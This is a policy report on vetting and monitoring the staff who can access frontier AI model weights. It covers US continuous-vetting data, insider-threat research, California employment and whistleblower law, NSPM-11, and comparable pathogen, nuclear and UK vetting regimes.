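Suppose our engineer has a clearance and stops paying her mortgage. The lender's report triggers an alert, and DCSA assesses whether it is valid and worth pursuing. Route Fifty's *DOD launches 'continuous vetting'* (2021) notes that human analysts have to sort out false hits. If the alert passes this assessment, investigators gather facts, such as whether she lost money in a divorce. An adjudicator then upholds, suspends or revokes her clearance, according to a DCSA summary (2022). ODNI requires agencies to act at once on any alert that suggests an imminent and serious threat.

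An alert does not suspend access by itself, so the engineer would normally keep working while it is unresolved. But *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports a complaint from the contractor MANTECH that unresolved alerts have kept employees from moving to new positions or programmes. DCSA replied that it has trouble contacting some of the people concerned. Employers may not know what the problem is, either. In a survey for GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2025), an estimated 35% of contractors had at least some difficulty getting information about investigations that followed alerts.

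In one year, the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals reviewed 1,024 statements of reasons and rejected 90 of them, almost 9%, as factually or legally inaccurate, according to NISPPAC. These documents set out the government's case for denying or revoking a clearance, and investigators and adjudicators had already worked on the cases. A developer's security team has less practice, so it should expect to make mistakes at least as often and needs someone else to read its cases before it acts.

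### Enrolment, alerts and outcomes

DCSA's *Personnel Vetting* (2025) reports that about 4.18 million people were under continuous vetting in fiscal 2025. For industry alone, Jamison gives 948,000 and ClearanceJobs gives 984,000, so one of them may have transposed two digits. By June 2026, the programme covered 78% of everyone the government vets. Those not yet covered were mostly in less sensitive jobs. Only 54% of people in "public trust" jobs, which carry responsibility but do not affect national security, had been enrolled, although the Performance Accountability Council had planned to finish enrolling them by September 2025.

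Enrolment figures also overstate coverage. According to GAO in 2025, DCSA's director had confirmed that some enrolled public-trust staff were not yet being vetted continuously. A developer that reports how many employees it has enrolled in monitoring should have to explain what it checks.

*Personnel Vetting* (Czyz 2026), GAO's testimony to Congress, reports that the number of alerts needing review rose from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal 2023 to more than 100,000 in April–June 2025. Jones measured the bars in a government chart and estimated that alerts then peaked at about 125,000 a quarter before falling to around 50,000. The government has not explained the fall. Jones puts the rate for October–December 2025 at 1.13 new actionable alerts per 100 people enrolled. An alert is "actionable" if someone has to review new information, so it does not imply wrongdoing.

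Some alerts take much more work than others. The number of alerts waiting for investigators to resolve a serious issue tripled from 9,000 to 27,000 in April–June 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council. Jamison reports that the Department of Homeland Security handled more than 500,000 alerts in one quarter and rated 92% of them low risk, 6% medium and 2% high. Its count is several times the government-wide total in the council's chart, so the department must be counting something broader, perhaps every database match.

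The council's quarterly reports do not show how many people lost a clearance because of an alert. The director of the hearings office told NISPPAC that 98% of clearance applications and reinvestigations end favourably, but that figure includes new applicants and is not broken down by whether someone triggered an alert. It still suggests that a developer rejecting 10% of its candidates under similar criteria would be unusually strict.

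### Delays, costs and what auditors found

Continuous vetting still runs on old computer systems. The Defense Department began building a replacement, the National Background Investigation Services, in 2016 and expected to finish in 2019. It now aims for fiscal 2027, and Czyz found that the schedule was still unreliable. The department spent $2.4 billion on the new system and its predecessors through fiscal 2024, and expects to spend another $2.2 billion through 2031. A third of the agencies that GAO surveyed said the delays had disrupted continuous vetting. According to the House Oversight Committee's *Hearing Wrap Up*, DCSA's acting director, Justin Overbaugh, blamed past leaders for a lack of vision and accountability that "allowed DCSA to fail".

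A developer with a few hundred privileged staff does not need a system this large, but it can have the same problem if it starts generating alerts before it has the people and software to handle them.

Auditors have offered little evidence on whether continuous vetting stops insiders. GAO asked 45 agencies whether the wider reform had improved their ability to manage risk when bringing in new staff, and 51% said it had at least somewhat. Among contractors, an estimated 22% saw an improvement and 45% saw no change. These are opinions about onboarding, and nobody measured how many harmful insiders the new system caught that the old one would have missed. The agencies said the main benefit of continuous vetting was timely information about their staff. Even the basic statistics are doubtful. According to ClearanceJobs, GAO found widespread errors in clearance data that included figures on continuous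 vetting.

The system's clearest advantage is that it quickly finds arrests, debts and other events that leave an official record. It probably would not have helped much in the technology cases above, because they involved no known arrests or debts that would have triggered an alert.

### When insiders turn

Martin and Mercer's finding that most known insiders became active after joining is the main reason to keep checking employees after hiring. *Changes in Espionage by Americans*, a 2008 report by the Defense Department's research centre PERSEREC, covered 173 Americans who began spying between 1947 and 2007, and a 2017 update covered 209. Among those in the 2008 report who began after 1990, about two-thirds had volunteered and about 80% had received no payment.

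A volunteer usually needs access before having anything to offer, so these figures fit the view that most spies turn after they are hired. The figures do not establish when each person decided to spy. They also cover only spies whom investigators identified, many of them soldiers and officials, whose careers differ from those of AI researchers.

The critical-path model tries to explain how someone who joins an organisation comes to betray it. Eric Shaw and Laura Sellers set it out in 2015 in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*. It has four elements: personal predispositions, stressful events, concerning behaviour, and a poor response by the organisation. Suppose an engineer has a history of breaking rules when he feels slighted. His project is cancelled during his divorce. He begins quarrelling with colleagues and opening files he does not need. His manager ignores this for months,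 then humiliates him in a meeting and leaves his access unchanged.

Only the history of rule-breaking would exist at hiring, and the company is responsible for the manager's response. If the model is right, a developer that treats people decently and deals with problems early can prevent some cases that no background check would prevent.

The evidence for the model comes largely from case studies. *Ten Tales of Betrayal* (2005), an earlier PERSEREC study by Shaw and Lynn Fischer, examined ten insiders who worked in information technology. Without a comparison group of employees who stayed loyal after a divorce and a cancelled project, nobody can say how much these events raise the risk. The low share of disgruntled insiders in Carnegie Mellon University's cases suggests that many insiders do not follow such a visible path, although their employers may have missed the signs. The model is therefore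 reasonable for deciding when a manager should talk to someone, but it is a poor basis for a risk score.

### What a private developer can do after hiring

A developer cannot subscribe to the government's terrorism or travel databases, but it can see what employees do on its own systems. The US cybersecurity agency CISA publishes an *Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* for organisations setting up an insider threat programme. *CISA Issues Updated Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the agency added new case studies to the guide in September 2026.

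Declarations are the cheapest measure. Privileged staff would list their outside jobs, company directorships, investments in competitors, paid foreign work and contact with foreign officials once a year, and report any change within a few days. A dishonest employee may leave something out, but a search of company registers may reveal an undeclared directorship, which is much easier to prove than disloyalty.

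People will disclose more if they don't automatically lose their access for doing so. An official quoted by Joint Base San Antonio said that the government prefers to hear about an incident before the system generates an alert, and that people who come forward will most likely get help. A developer could make the same promise to employees who report debts, threats to relatives or approaches by strangers.

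When an employee moves to a job with access to the model weights, it is a good time to screen them again. They want the job, so they are likely to consent, and if the company finds a problem, it can decline to grant access instead of revoking it.

Full repeat investigations are harder to justify. The SL5 Standard calls for re-screening custodians every 13 months, but a typical engineer's education, past jobs and criminal record will not have changed since the last check. A short interview about what has changed, plus a full investigation every five years or after a serious alert, would probably find nearly as much and cost far less.

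Behavioural analytics software builds a baseline of each employee's normal activity and flags departures from it, such as a large transfer at 3 a.m. or a search through another team's files. It suits jobs with a steady routine. A researcher who joins a new project will open hundreds of unfamiliar files for good reasons, and if a thief copies a little every day, the copying may become part of the baseline. Fixed rules about the weights, such as flagging every attempt to copy them, are harder to evade by copying gradually.

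When someone resigns, the company should review their recent downloads, end their access to the weights the same day, collect their devices and remind them what they may not take. It usually cannot stop them from joining a competitor, because California law voids most non-compete agreements. The company should also stop checking their records once they leave. ODNI requires agencies to end continuous vetting when a person leaves government work, and a former employer has even less reason to continue.

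### A worked example: 200 privileged staff

Suppose a developer monitors 200 people who can reach the model weights or the systems that protect them. It buys a service that watches public records, and runs analytics on their computer use. The first assumption below comes from the government's figures and the others are invented:

- Records produce 1.13 alerts per 100 people each quarter, as in the government's programme.
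- The analytics flag one in every 1,000 working days, and each person works 240 days a year.
- One alert in ten needs a proper inquiry, and one in 50 leads to a change in someone's access.
- One privileged employee in 1,000 begins to misuse their access each year, and the alerts catch half of them.

| | Expected number per year |
|---|---|
| Alerts from records | 9 |
| Alerts from computer use | 48 |
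| Total alerts | 57 |
| Alerts that need a proper inquiry | 6 |
| Alerts that change someone's access | 1 |
| Harmful insiders caught | 0.1, or one every ten years |

The company would review about one alert a week, and only one in 570 would expose a harmful insider, because harmful insiders are rare. The polygraph has the same problem. But reviewing an alert means checking a fact, such as whether a manager approved a transfer, and a reviewer can clear most innocent people in an hour without their ever knowing.

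Following up on alerts takes about 180 hours a year, at one hour for each alert and 20 more for each inquiry. Spending 40 hours investigating each of the 200 people every 13 months would take about 7,400 hours a year, roughly 40 times as much. This comparison slightly overstates the advantage of alerts, because an interview can uncover things that no database or log contains. It still suggests that a developer should set up monitoring before it pays for frequent full investigations.

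The result depends on how the company tunes the software. If the analytics flag each employee, on average, on one working day in 100, they produce 480 alerts a year, or two every working day, and reviewers may start approving them without looking. The figure for records is probably too high for a private company, which can search fewer records. At the government's peak in mid-2025, however, the rate was closer to three alerts per 100 people each quarter, which would mean 24 alerts a year for the company.

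Speed matters more than any of these numbers when someone tries to copy the weights. The Department of Homeland Security took an average of 13 days to review an alert, according to Jamison, but a thief could finish in hours. The system therefore has to block any transfer of the weights until a second person approves it. Alerts are better suited to slower changes, such as growing debts or a new outside job.

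### What the law allows during employment

Under California's rules on outside reports, it is doubtful whether one signature at hiring can authorise indefinite updates from a monitoring service. The cautious course is to renew the disclosure and authorisation every year. An employee who refuses can stay on in a job without access to the model weights, if the company has one to offer.

Arrest alerts are among the most useful alerts from the government's system, but an employer in California can do much less with them. Section 432.7 of the California Labor Code generally forbids employers to base decisions on an arrest that did not lead to a conviction. An employer may ask about an arrest if the employee is out on bail or awaiting trial on their own recognisance. A developer that learns of an arrest for computer theft could therefore ask about it and review the employee's logs, but should base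 any decision on what it finds in the logs.

California's privacy law covers employees as well as customers. A developer must tell staff what personal information it collects and why, and must assess the risks before using certain kinds of automated monitoring to draw conclusions about them. From 1 January 2027, further duties apply when software makes significant employment decisions, such as suspensions and dismissals, without real human involvement. These duties include notice, an explanation on request and, in some cases, a right to opt out. The state's civil-rights regulations separately prohibit automated systems that discriminate. An analytics tool that treated every call to China as suspicious could break those rules even if nobody intended to discriminate.

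A company can avoid most of the duties that apply to automated decisions by having a person decide, provided the person knows how to interpret the system's output, looks at other evidence and has the authority to overrule the output.

Security teams may overlook that federal labour law also limits monitoring. The National Labor Relations Act protects most non-supervisory employees when they act together over pay or working conditions, with or without a union. Spying on that activity can be illegal even if the employer never punishes anyone. A tool that flags a new group chat among 30 engineers could easily pick up a discussion of salaries. California also forbids employers from controlling their employees' political activities, so a developer should not treat support for AI regulation as a sign of disloyalty.

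### Monitoring and staff who raise safety concerns

An employee preparing a safety complaint can trigger many of the same alerts in monitoring software as an employee stealing data. Suppose a researcher believes that her company has hidden a dangerous test result. Within a few days of an argument with her manager, she opens reports from a project she doesn't work on, saves copies, and contacts a lawyer and a state official. An analytics tool would flag the unusual access, the copying and the outside contacts.

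The law gives some protection to employees who report concerns. Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code forbids retaliation against employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of law, whether to the government or to someone at the company with authority to investigate. SB 53 adds protection for reports of catastrophic danger, but only for employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. It also requires large frontier developers to offer those employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. Federal trade-secret law protects confidential disclosures to officials or a lawyer made to report a suspected violation of law.

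These protections mostly help after the company has retaliated, and the employee would have to show why it acted. A company that records everything can usually find some rule broken by anyone it wants to dismiss. Colleagues who see a critic lose her job over an old download may keep quiet, even if the security team really was worried about the download. An anonymous reporting channel offers little protection if the company's software logs who opened the page.

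A developer can reduce these risks considerably by limiting what the security team can see and who can direct it:

- The reporting channel runs on an outside service, and the company does not log visits to it or to regulators' websites.
- The security team writes down its triggers in advance, and criticism of the company is never one of them.
- Nobody can search a named employee's records without a written reason and the approval of a second person outside the employee's chain of command. The system logs every search.
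- Someone who does not report to the executives, such as an outside lawyer or a board committee, reviews any action against a person who recently raised a concern.
- The employee sees the evidence and can answer it, as a contractor's employee can before losing a clearance.

The government faces the same tension. Federal News Network reports that agencies considering whether to share insider-threat information with contractors want employees to be able to appeal if that information leads to discipline or the loss of a clearance.

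These safeguards could help a thief, who might file a safety complaint to protect himself from investigation. The company should therefore be able to suspend anyone's access to the weights immediately, including a whistleblower's, so that a thief does not gain time to finish copying them. It should keep paying the suspended person and let them continue their other work. The outside reviewer would have a short deadline, perhaps ten days, to decide whether the suspension was justified, so an honest critic would lose access for a week or two.

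The reviewer should also check whether employees who have raised safety concerns are more likely to face an inquiry than colleagues with similar access. If they are three times as likely, the triggers may be picking up dissent. With only a few complaints a year, it could take a long time to tell a real pattern from chance, so the reviewer would also need to read the individual cases.

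## Government help with vetting AI staff

A developer cannot find out what intelligence agencies know about someone it wants to hire. For example, an agency may have intercepted a call in which a foreign officer discussed the candidate. The government can also search visa and border records that no private employer can see.

The conference-room case suggests what employers cannot find out on their own. Prosecutors allege that a Saudi military official bought the business-class tickets on which Alfozan's wife and infant son left for Saudi Arabia in October 2026, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office was in contact with* (2026). OpenAI could hardly have found out who paid. But the allegation comes from a criminal investigation, and it does not show that the government had any information about him when OpenAI hired him in July 2025.

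Developers can hire people with some of the missing expertise. OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). A former officer knows how foreign intelligence services approach their targets, but no longer has access to government files. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that the federal government must treat developers' security as its own responsibility, not as a private business decision.

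A search of intelligence files finds only people whom an agency has already noticed, so a new agent with no earlier assignments looks the same as an honest graduate. An agency may also keep quiet about someone it suspects, because a refusal would warn the foreign service that its agent had been discovered.

### What the June 2026 memorandum offers

The government's main offer of help is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on 5 June. Most of it is about getting military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, but Section 4(c) directs four officials to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to help secure the most advanced AI. The four are the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defence secretary), the Secretary of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence, and the director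 of the National Security Agency (NSA). They are to work through the NSA's AI Security Center and consult the president's science adviser. Their 120-day deadline passed on 3 October.

The partnerships "may include" sharing threat intelligence, joint exercises in attacking AI systems, "assisting with personnel vetting", joint security research, better protection for data centres, and technical support like that given to defence contractors. The memorandum does not define the help with vetting, which could be anything from advice on what to ask candidates to running their names through intelligence databases. It also does not specify which staff the vetting would cover, whether they would have to consent, or what their employer would learn.

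The FBI leads counterintelligence work inside the United States and holds the national criminal records. It is among the memorandum's addressees, but section 4(c) gives it no task. DCSA, which handles security clearances for most contractors' staff, is part of the defence department, so the Secretary of War could assign it the work.

Agencies must carry out the memorandum within existing law and available funds, so it cannot override California's rules on background reports or open FBI records to developers. It also creates no enforceable rights. A developer cannot demand help, and an engineer who loses a job because of an agency's mistake cannot rely on the memorandum to challenge that mistake.

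### What has followed

As of early December 2026, two months after the deadline, no agency appears to have announced a vetting programme for AI staff. Some work may be secret, since the memorandum also ordered a classified annex, and a company that receives such help has little reason to disclose it.

Officials made statements after Alfozan's arrest, but apparently no order, bill or programme on vetting followed. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said his agency was "committed to safeguarding America's cutting-edge intellectual property from foreign threats", according to the Los Angeles Times. Clayton also chairs the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force. After its first meeting, he cited the case as evidence of how far people will go to overtake the United States, though he did not say that a state was behind it. The force set up committees on reporting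 and response, critical infrastructure, and law enforcement and accountability, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are 'Realities' Of The AI Race*. None of the committees has vetting as its stated subject, though any of them could take it up.

The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 seems to do no more. The Associated Press's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls for the industry to* describes a 308-word text under which developers follow safety protocols and set up internal teams to monitor their own progress. On 3 December the companies agreed on deadlines for carrying it out (CNA, 2026). By 31 December they are to form the internal team and hire an outside auditor. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for internal controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. The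 controls concern how models behave, such as whether they get into systems in unexpected ways. The milestones don't require rules about who may access the model weights, though a company could add them.

Proposals for government help predate the memorandum. In a submission to the government, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommended that officials help builders, operators and users of advanced AI data centres screen personnel (IFP, 2025). It also proposed tying federal assistance for such projects to security requirements, which would give companies a reason to accept them. *AI Security Priorities* cites section 1627 of the defence authorisation bill for fiscal 2026 as an example of how Congress could set insider-threat requirements for companies that sell AI to the Defense Department. It lists unresolved questions about that approach, including which companies the president could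 designate and how the government would protect their trade secrets.

### Clearances, tailored investigations and recommendations

The most established route is for staff to get security clearances through a classified contract. Investigators can then search intelligence records, and cleared staff can receive classified briefings about threats to their company. But because of the limits on who can be cleared, perhaps five of a developer's 40 weight custodians would qualify.

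*AI Security Priorities* suggests a second possibility, a tailored investigation that uses parts of the clearance process without granting a clearance. For example, the government might check only whether a custodian has ties to foreign intelligence, and leave debts and drug use to the company. More than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society contributed to the agenda. They ranked adapted government background checks tenth for cost-effectiveness but outside the top ten for importance.

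The government already investigates some contractors' staff who have no access to classified information. In *NASA v. Nelson* (2011), university-employed scientists doing unclassified work at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory objected to questions about drug treatment and to open-ended questions put to their references. The Supreme Court allowed the checks, but it relied partly on the government's interest in managing its own facilities, and a commercial developer's offices are not government facilities. The Privacy Act also generally stops agencies from disclosing records about citizens and permanent residents without their written consent. A custodian could consent to the release of ordinary records, but that consent would not declassify intelligence.

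Just Security proposes that the government keep sensitive findings to itself and tell the developer only whether an agency advises giving the person access. This would avoid much of the conflict with California's ICRAA, because the developer would have no report to hand over. The Act's definition of a reporting agency also excludes agencies that keep records mainly for law enforcement.

The developer would still be responsible for how it used the advice. Suppose an agency advises against hiring a Chinese-born engineer without giving a reason, and the company rejects him. If he sues, the company has to defend its decision without knowing the reason for the agency's advice. Title VII's national-security exception would probably not help, because a voluntary partnership imposes no legal security requirement.

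| Route | Legal basis | What the company learns | Who may appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance through a classified contract | Existing rules for defence contractors | Whether the employee is cleared | The employee, to an administrative judge |
| Tailored investigation without a clearance | NSPM-11 permits help, but searches of FBI or intelligence records for commercial jobs would probably need a new law | Depends on the design and on the employee's consent | Nobody, unless the law or the agency provides for it |
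| Recommendation without the intelligence | As for a tailored investigation | A yes, a no, or suggested limits on access | Nobody, unless the law or the agency provides for it |

Nvidia, the chip maker, used something close to the last route in November 2026. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned amid reports of alleged affairs, including one with a woman whom US officials suspected of links to Chinese intelligence. The board reinstated him on 23 November. In a statement quoted in Mint's *Nvidia brings back Jensen Huang as CEO amid China 'spy' affair row*, the board said that "input from senior levels of the United States government", which it did not publish, had made it confident that he posed no national security risk.

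President Trump had publicly called for Huang's return the day before, according to *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026). Trump later said the attorney general had confirmed that the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct. The officials' conclusion may well be correct, and a committee of independent directors is still investigating. But outsiders cannot tell how thoroughly anyone searched the files, or whether the president's wishes affected the answer. An engineer unknown to the president also could not expect the same attention.

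### FBI checks on people who handle dangerous pathogens

War on the Rocks (2025) compares companies working towards advanced general AI with "private nuclear facilities or bioweapons labs". The government already helps vet civilians who work with dangerous pathogens or in nuclear plants, many of whom never see a classified document.

Anyone who works with the most dangerous germs and toxins, such as the Ebola virus or the bacteria that cause anthrax, first needs a security risk assessment by the FBI. Congress required this in 2002, after someone mailed anthrax spores to politicians and journalists. The law applies to universities and companies as well as government laboratories.

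The laboratory nominates the scientist, who fills in a form and gives fingerprints. The FBI then searches its databases for facts that bar her from access by law:

- a conviction or pending charge for a crime that carries more than a year in prison, or flight from justice
- unlawful drug use, or a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces
- commitment to a mental institution, or a court's finding of serious mental incapacity
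- unlawful presence in the United States
- citizenship of a country that the government lists as a sponsor of terrorism, unless she is a permanent resident

The FBI also reports whether a law-enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects the person being screened of terrorism or of acting for a foreign power. If so, the department that runs the programme (Health or Agriculture, depending on the germ) decides whether to refuse or limit their access, because suspicion does not bar them automatically.

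An assessment usually takes weeks, and approval lasts up to three years. Refusals appear to be rare, probably well under 1%, as one would expect when the grounds for refusal are narrow and laboratories know them in advance. The low rate is weak evidence either way about whether the check stops spies.

A scientist who is refused can appeal to the department and then go to court. The government can show secret evidence to the decision-maker without showing it to her. The statute therefore already combines what developers and their staff want, which is a yes-or-no answer that protects intelligence sources and a way to contest it. Her case is much weaker if she cannot see the evidence, but she has more recourse than NSPM-11 would give an AI engineer.

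The engineer from earlier sections would pass this check. Her bankruptcy is irrelevant, and her brother's job at a foreign ministry matters only if an agency suspects her of working for his government. Nationality would not bar a Chinese researcher on an H-1B visa, since China is not on the terrorism list. The law therefore lets foreign scientists work with anthrax after individual checks, which makes it harder to argue that no such check could be enough for access to model weights.

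The FBI's check does little to assess character, though. The bureau concluded that Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist who worked on anthrax vaccines, mailed the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. No court tested this conclusion, because Ivins died in 2008 before prosecutors charged him. Since 2012, laboratories that hold the most dangerous agents have also had to assess for themselves whether staff are suitable, both before and after granting them access.

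### Access authorisation at nuclear plants

At nuclear power plants, the employer decides who gets access, under rules that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets and enforces through inspections. Nobody may enter the protected parts of a plant without an escort until the operator has found them trustworthy and reliable.

The operator verifies the worker's identity, asks past employers about roughly the last three years, and checks credit history and character references. It sends fingerprints to the FBI through the NRC and receives the criminal record, which is more than an AI developer can get. The worker also takes a psychological assessment and drug and alcohol tests. Once she has access, supervisors and colleagues must report worrying behaviour.

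Operators repeat the criminal and credit checks at least every five years, or every three for people in the most sensitive posts. That group includes anyone with administrative control over the plant's important computer systems. An AI statute could use almost the same category, because it would cover administrators who can grant themselves access to model weights.

The process typically takes weeks. It is faster for contractors who move from plant to plant, because operators share records and can rely on one another's recent checks. Each operator decides its own cases, so there is no single refusal rate like the FBI's. Around 1% of drug and alcohol tests lead to a violation, which gives a partial idea of how often workers are refused. If an operator turns a worker down, it must explain why, and the worker can have an impartial manager review the decision. Other operators can see the refusal,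 so a mistake can hurt the worker's chances at other plants.

The nuclear system is strong at judging reliability and watching for changes, but its rules do not let operators search intelligence files. The pathogen system has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. An AI law could combine the two. The FBI would report legal bars and suspected foreign agents, and the developer would judge reliability and watch for changes, since each has the information for its part.

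Such a law would have to specify which models are dangerous enough to justify the checks. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that federal agencies publish hazard levels for AI within six months, modelled on those for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. Congress could then require vetting only for people with access to models above a certain level, so a company that makes only weaker models would not need to fingerprint anyone.

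### Vetting in the United Kingdom

Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, where American clearances and employment law are of little use. UK Security Vetting, a government agency, investigates people there at several levels. A Security Check covers criminal, credit and MI5 records, and is the usual level for regular access to secret material. Developed Vetting, for top-secret material, adds a long interview, a closer look at finances, and inquiries to referees. The agency has aimed to complete a Security Check in about 25 days and Developed Vetting in 95, but has had trouble meeting these targets.

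British vetting is more open to foreigners than the American system. Someone without British citizenship can often pass if they have lived in the country long enough to have a useful record to check, typically five years for a Security Check. A residency requirement would suit a company that recruits worldwide better than a citizenship rule, although a researcher who arrived last year would have to wait.

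Individuals and companies cannot apply for vetting themselves. A government department or an approved contractor has to sponsor the person for a role that needs it, so DeepMind could not put forward the staff who look after its model weights just because the weights are valuable. DeepMind can get free advice on insider risk from the National Protective Security Authority, which is part of MI5. Existing staff and contractors who lose their vetting status can eventually appeal to an independent panel, but job applicants cannot.

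### Political misuse

The government could refuse people for reasons unrelated to security. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revoke the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former cybersecurity official who had rejected Trump's claims about the 2020 election. The same order suspended the clearances of staff at Krebs's employer, the security company SentinelOne, pending a review. A developer would face similar pressure if all its custodians needed a government recommendation, and it could lose access to its own models without any finding against a particular employee.

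Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White* (2026) also cites two former officials who said that the federal centre for testing AI models had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that its findings could be altered or muted. The centre tests models, not people, but whoever vetted AI staff would also be tempted to please the president.

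A dispute between a company and an employee could also end up in the government's files. CNA's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says* reports that OpenAI dismissed three researchers in October 2026 for what the company called violations of its policies on sensitive information. The researchers argued that the firings could discourage staff from raising safety concerns. Under the government's clearance criteria, mishandling protected information counts against a person. If an agency accepted an employer's account without hearing the employee's, one company's disciplinary decision could keep that employee out of sensitive jobs at every frontier developer.

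The best protection is to write the criteria into law, as Congress did for pathogens, and have career officials apply them. The statute could state that criticism of the government, a company or AI is never a ground for refusal. It could also require the agency to publish how many people it refuses and how many win on appeal. *AI Security Priorities* recommends transparent enforcement and standard criteria for deciding which companies must comply. It also suggests a joint government-industry board to audit such partnerships. A board would help with policy disputes, but it should not see individual files.

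### Foreign staff, delay and state influence

Government vetting could become a way to exclude foreign researchers, because an agency with little information about an applicant may find it easier to say no. Just Security recommends that agencies publish a risk-based framework that bases decisions on contacts and conduct, so that companies do not have to infer the rules from letters like the one Anthropic received in June 2026. The law could also bar agencies from refusing someone for a lack of records. The developer could then give that person restricted access until it knows more about her.

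The length of the delay depends mainly on which queue AI staff join. If a dozen developers each nominated 200 people, the 2,400 nominees would equal about a quarter of 1% of the contractors' staff already under continuous vetting, so the extra work would be small. But if they waited as long as other Top Secret applicants, a new custodian would start eight months late, by which time her employer might have released several models. A separate vetting team with a fixed deadline would avoid this. If the agency missed the deadline, the developer could let her work under supervision, but it should not treat the lack of a decision as approval.

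The hardest objection to answer is that vetting would give the state influence over private research. NSPM-11, the memorandum that offers help with vetting, also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially modify an AI system the armed forces depend on without the government's approval. It requires them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. The defence department might therefore vet a company's staff while also making demands of the company as a customer. Anthropic's employment of people with ties to China already figured in its dispute with the department, so it could reasonably hesitate to send the department a list of everyone who can access its model weights, with details of their debts and foreign relatives.

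The memorandum promises respect for civil liberties and bars agencies from using AI for unlawful surveillance. EPIC, a privacy group, dismisses these passages as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). A developer would do better to rely on limits it can check. The agency that vets staff should not be a customer for the company's models, and it should be unable to use the information it collects for contracting, immigration enforcement or investigations of the company. Participation should stay voluntary until Congress sets the rules, and the company should be able to leave without losing other government business.

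The employee also needs someone who can test secret evidence on her behalf. In some national-security cases, British courts use special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who see the evidence and argue for the person concerned but generally cannot discuss it with them afterwards. For example, an informant might claim to have met the employee in a city she has never visited. An advocate who knew she had never been there could point out the mistake without revealing the informant. But if she had not told him before he read the file, he might be unable to ask.
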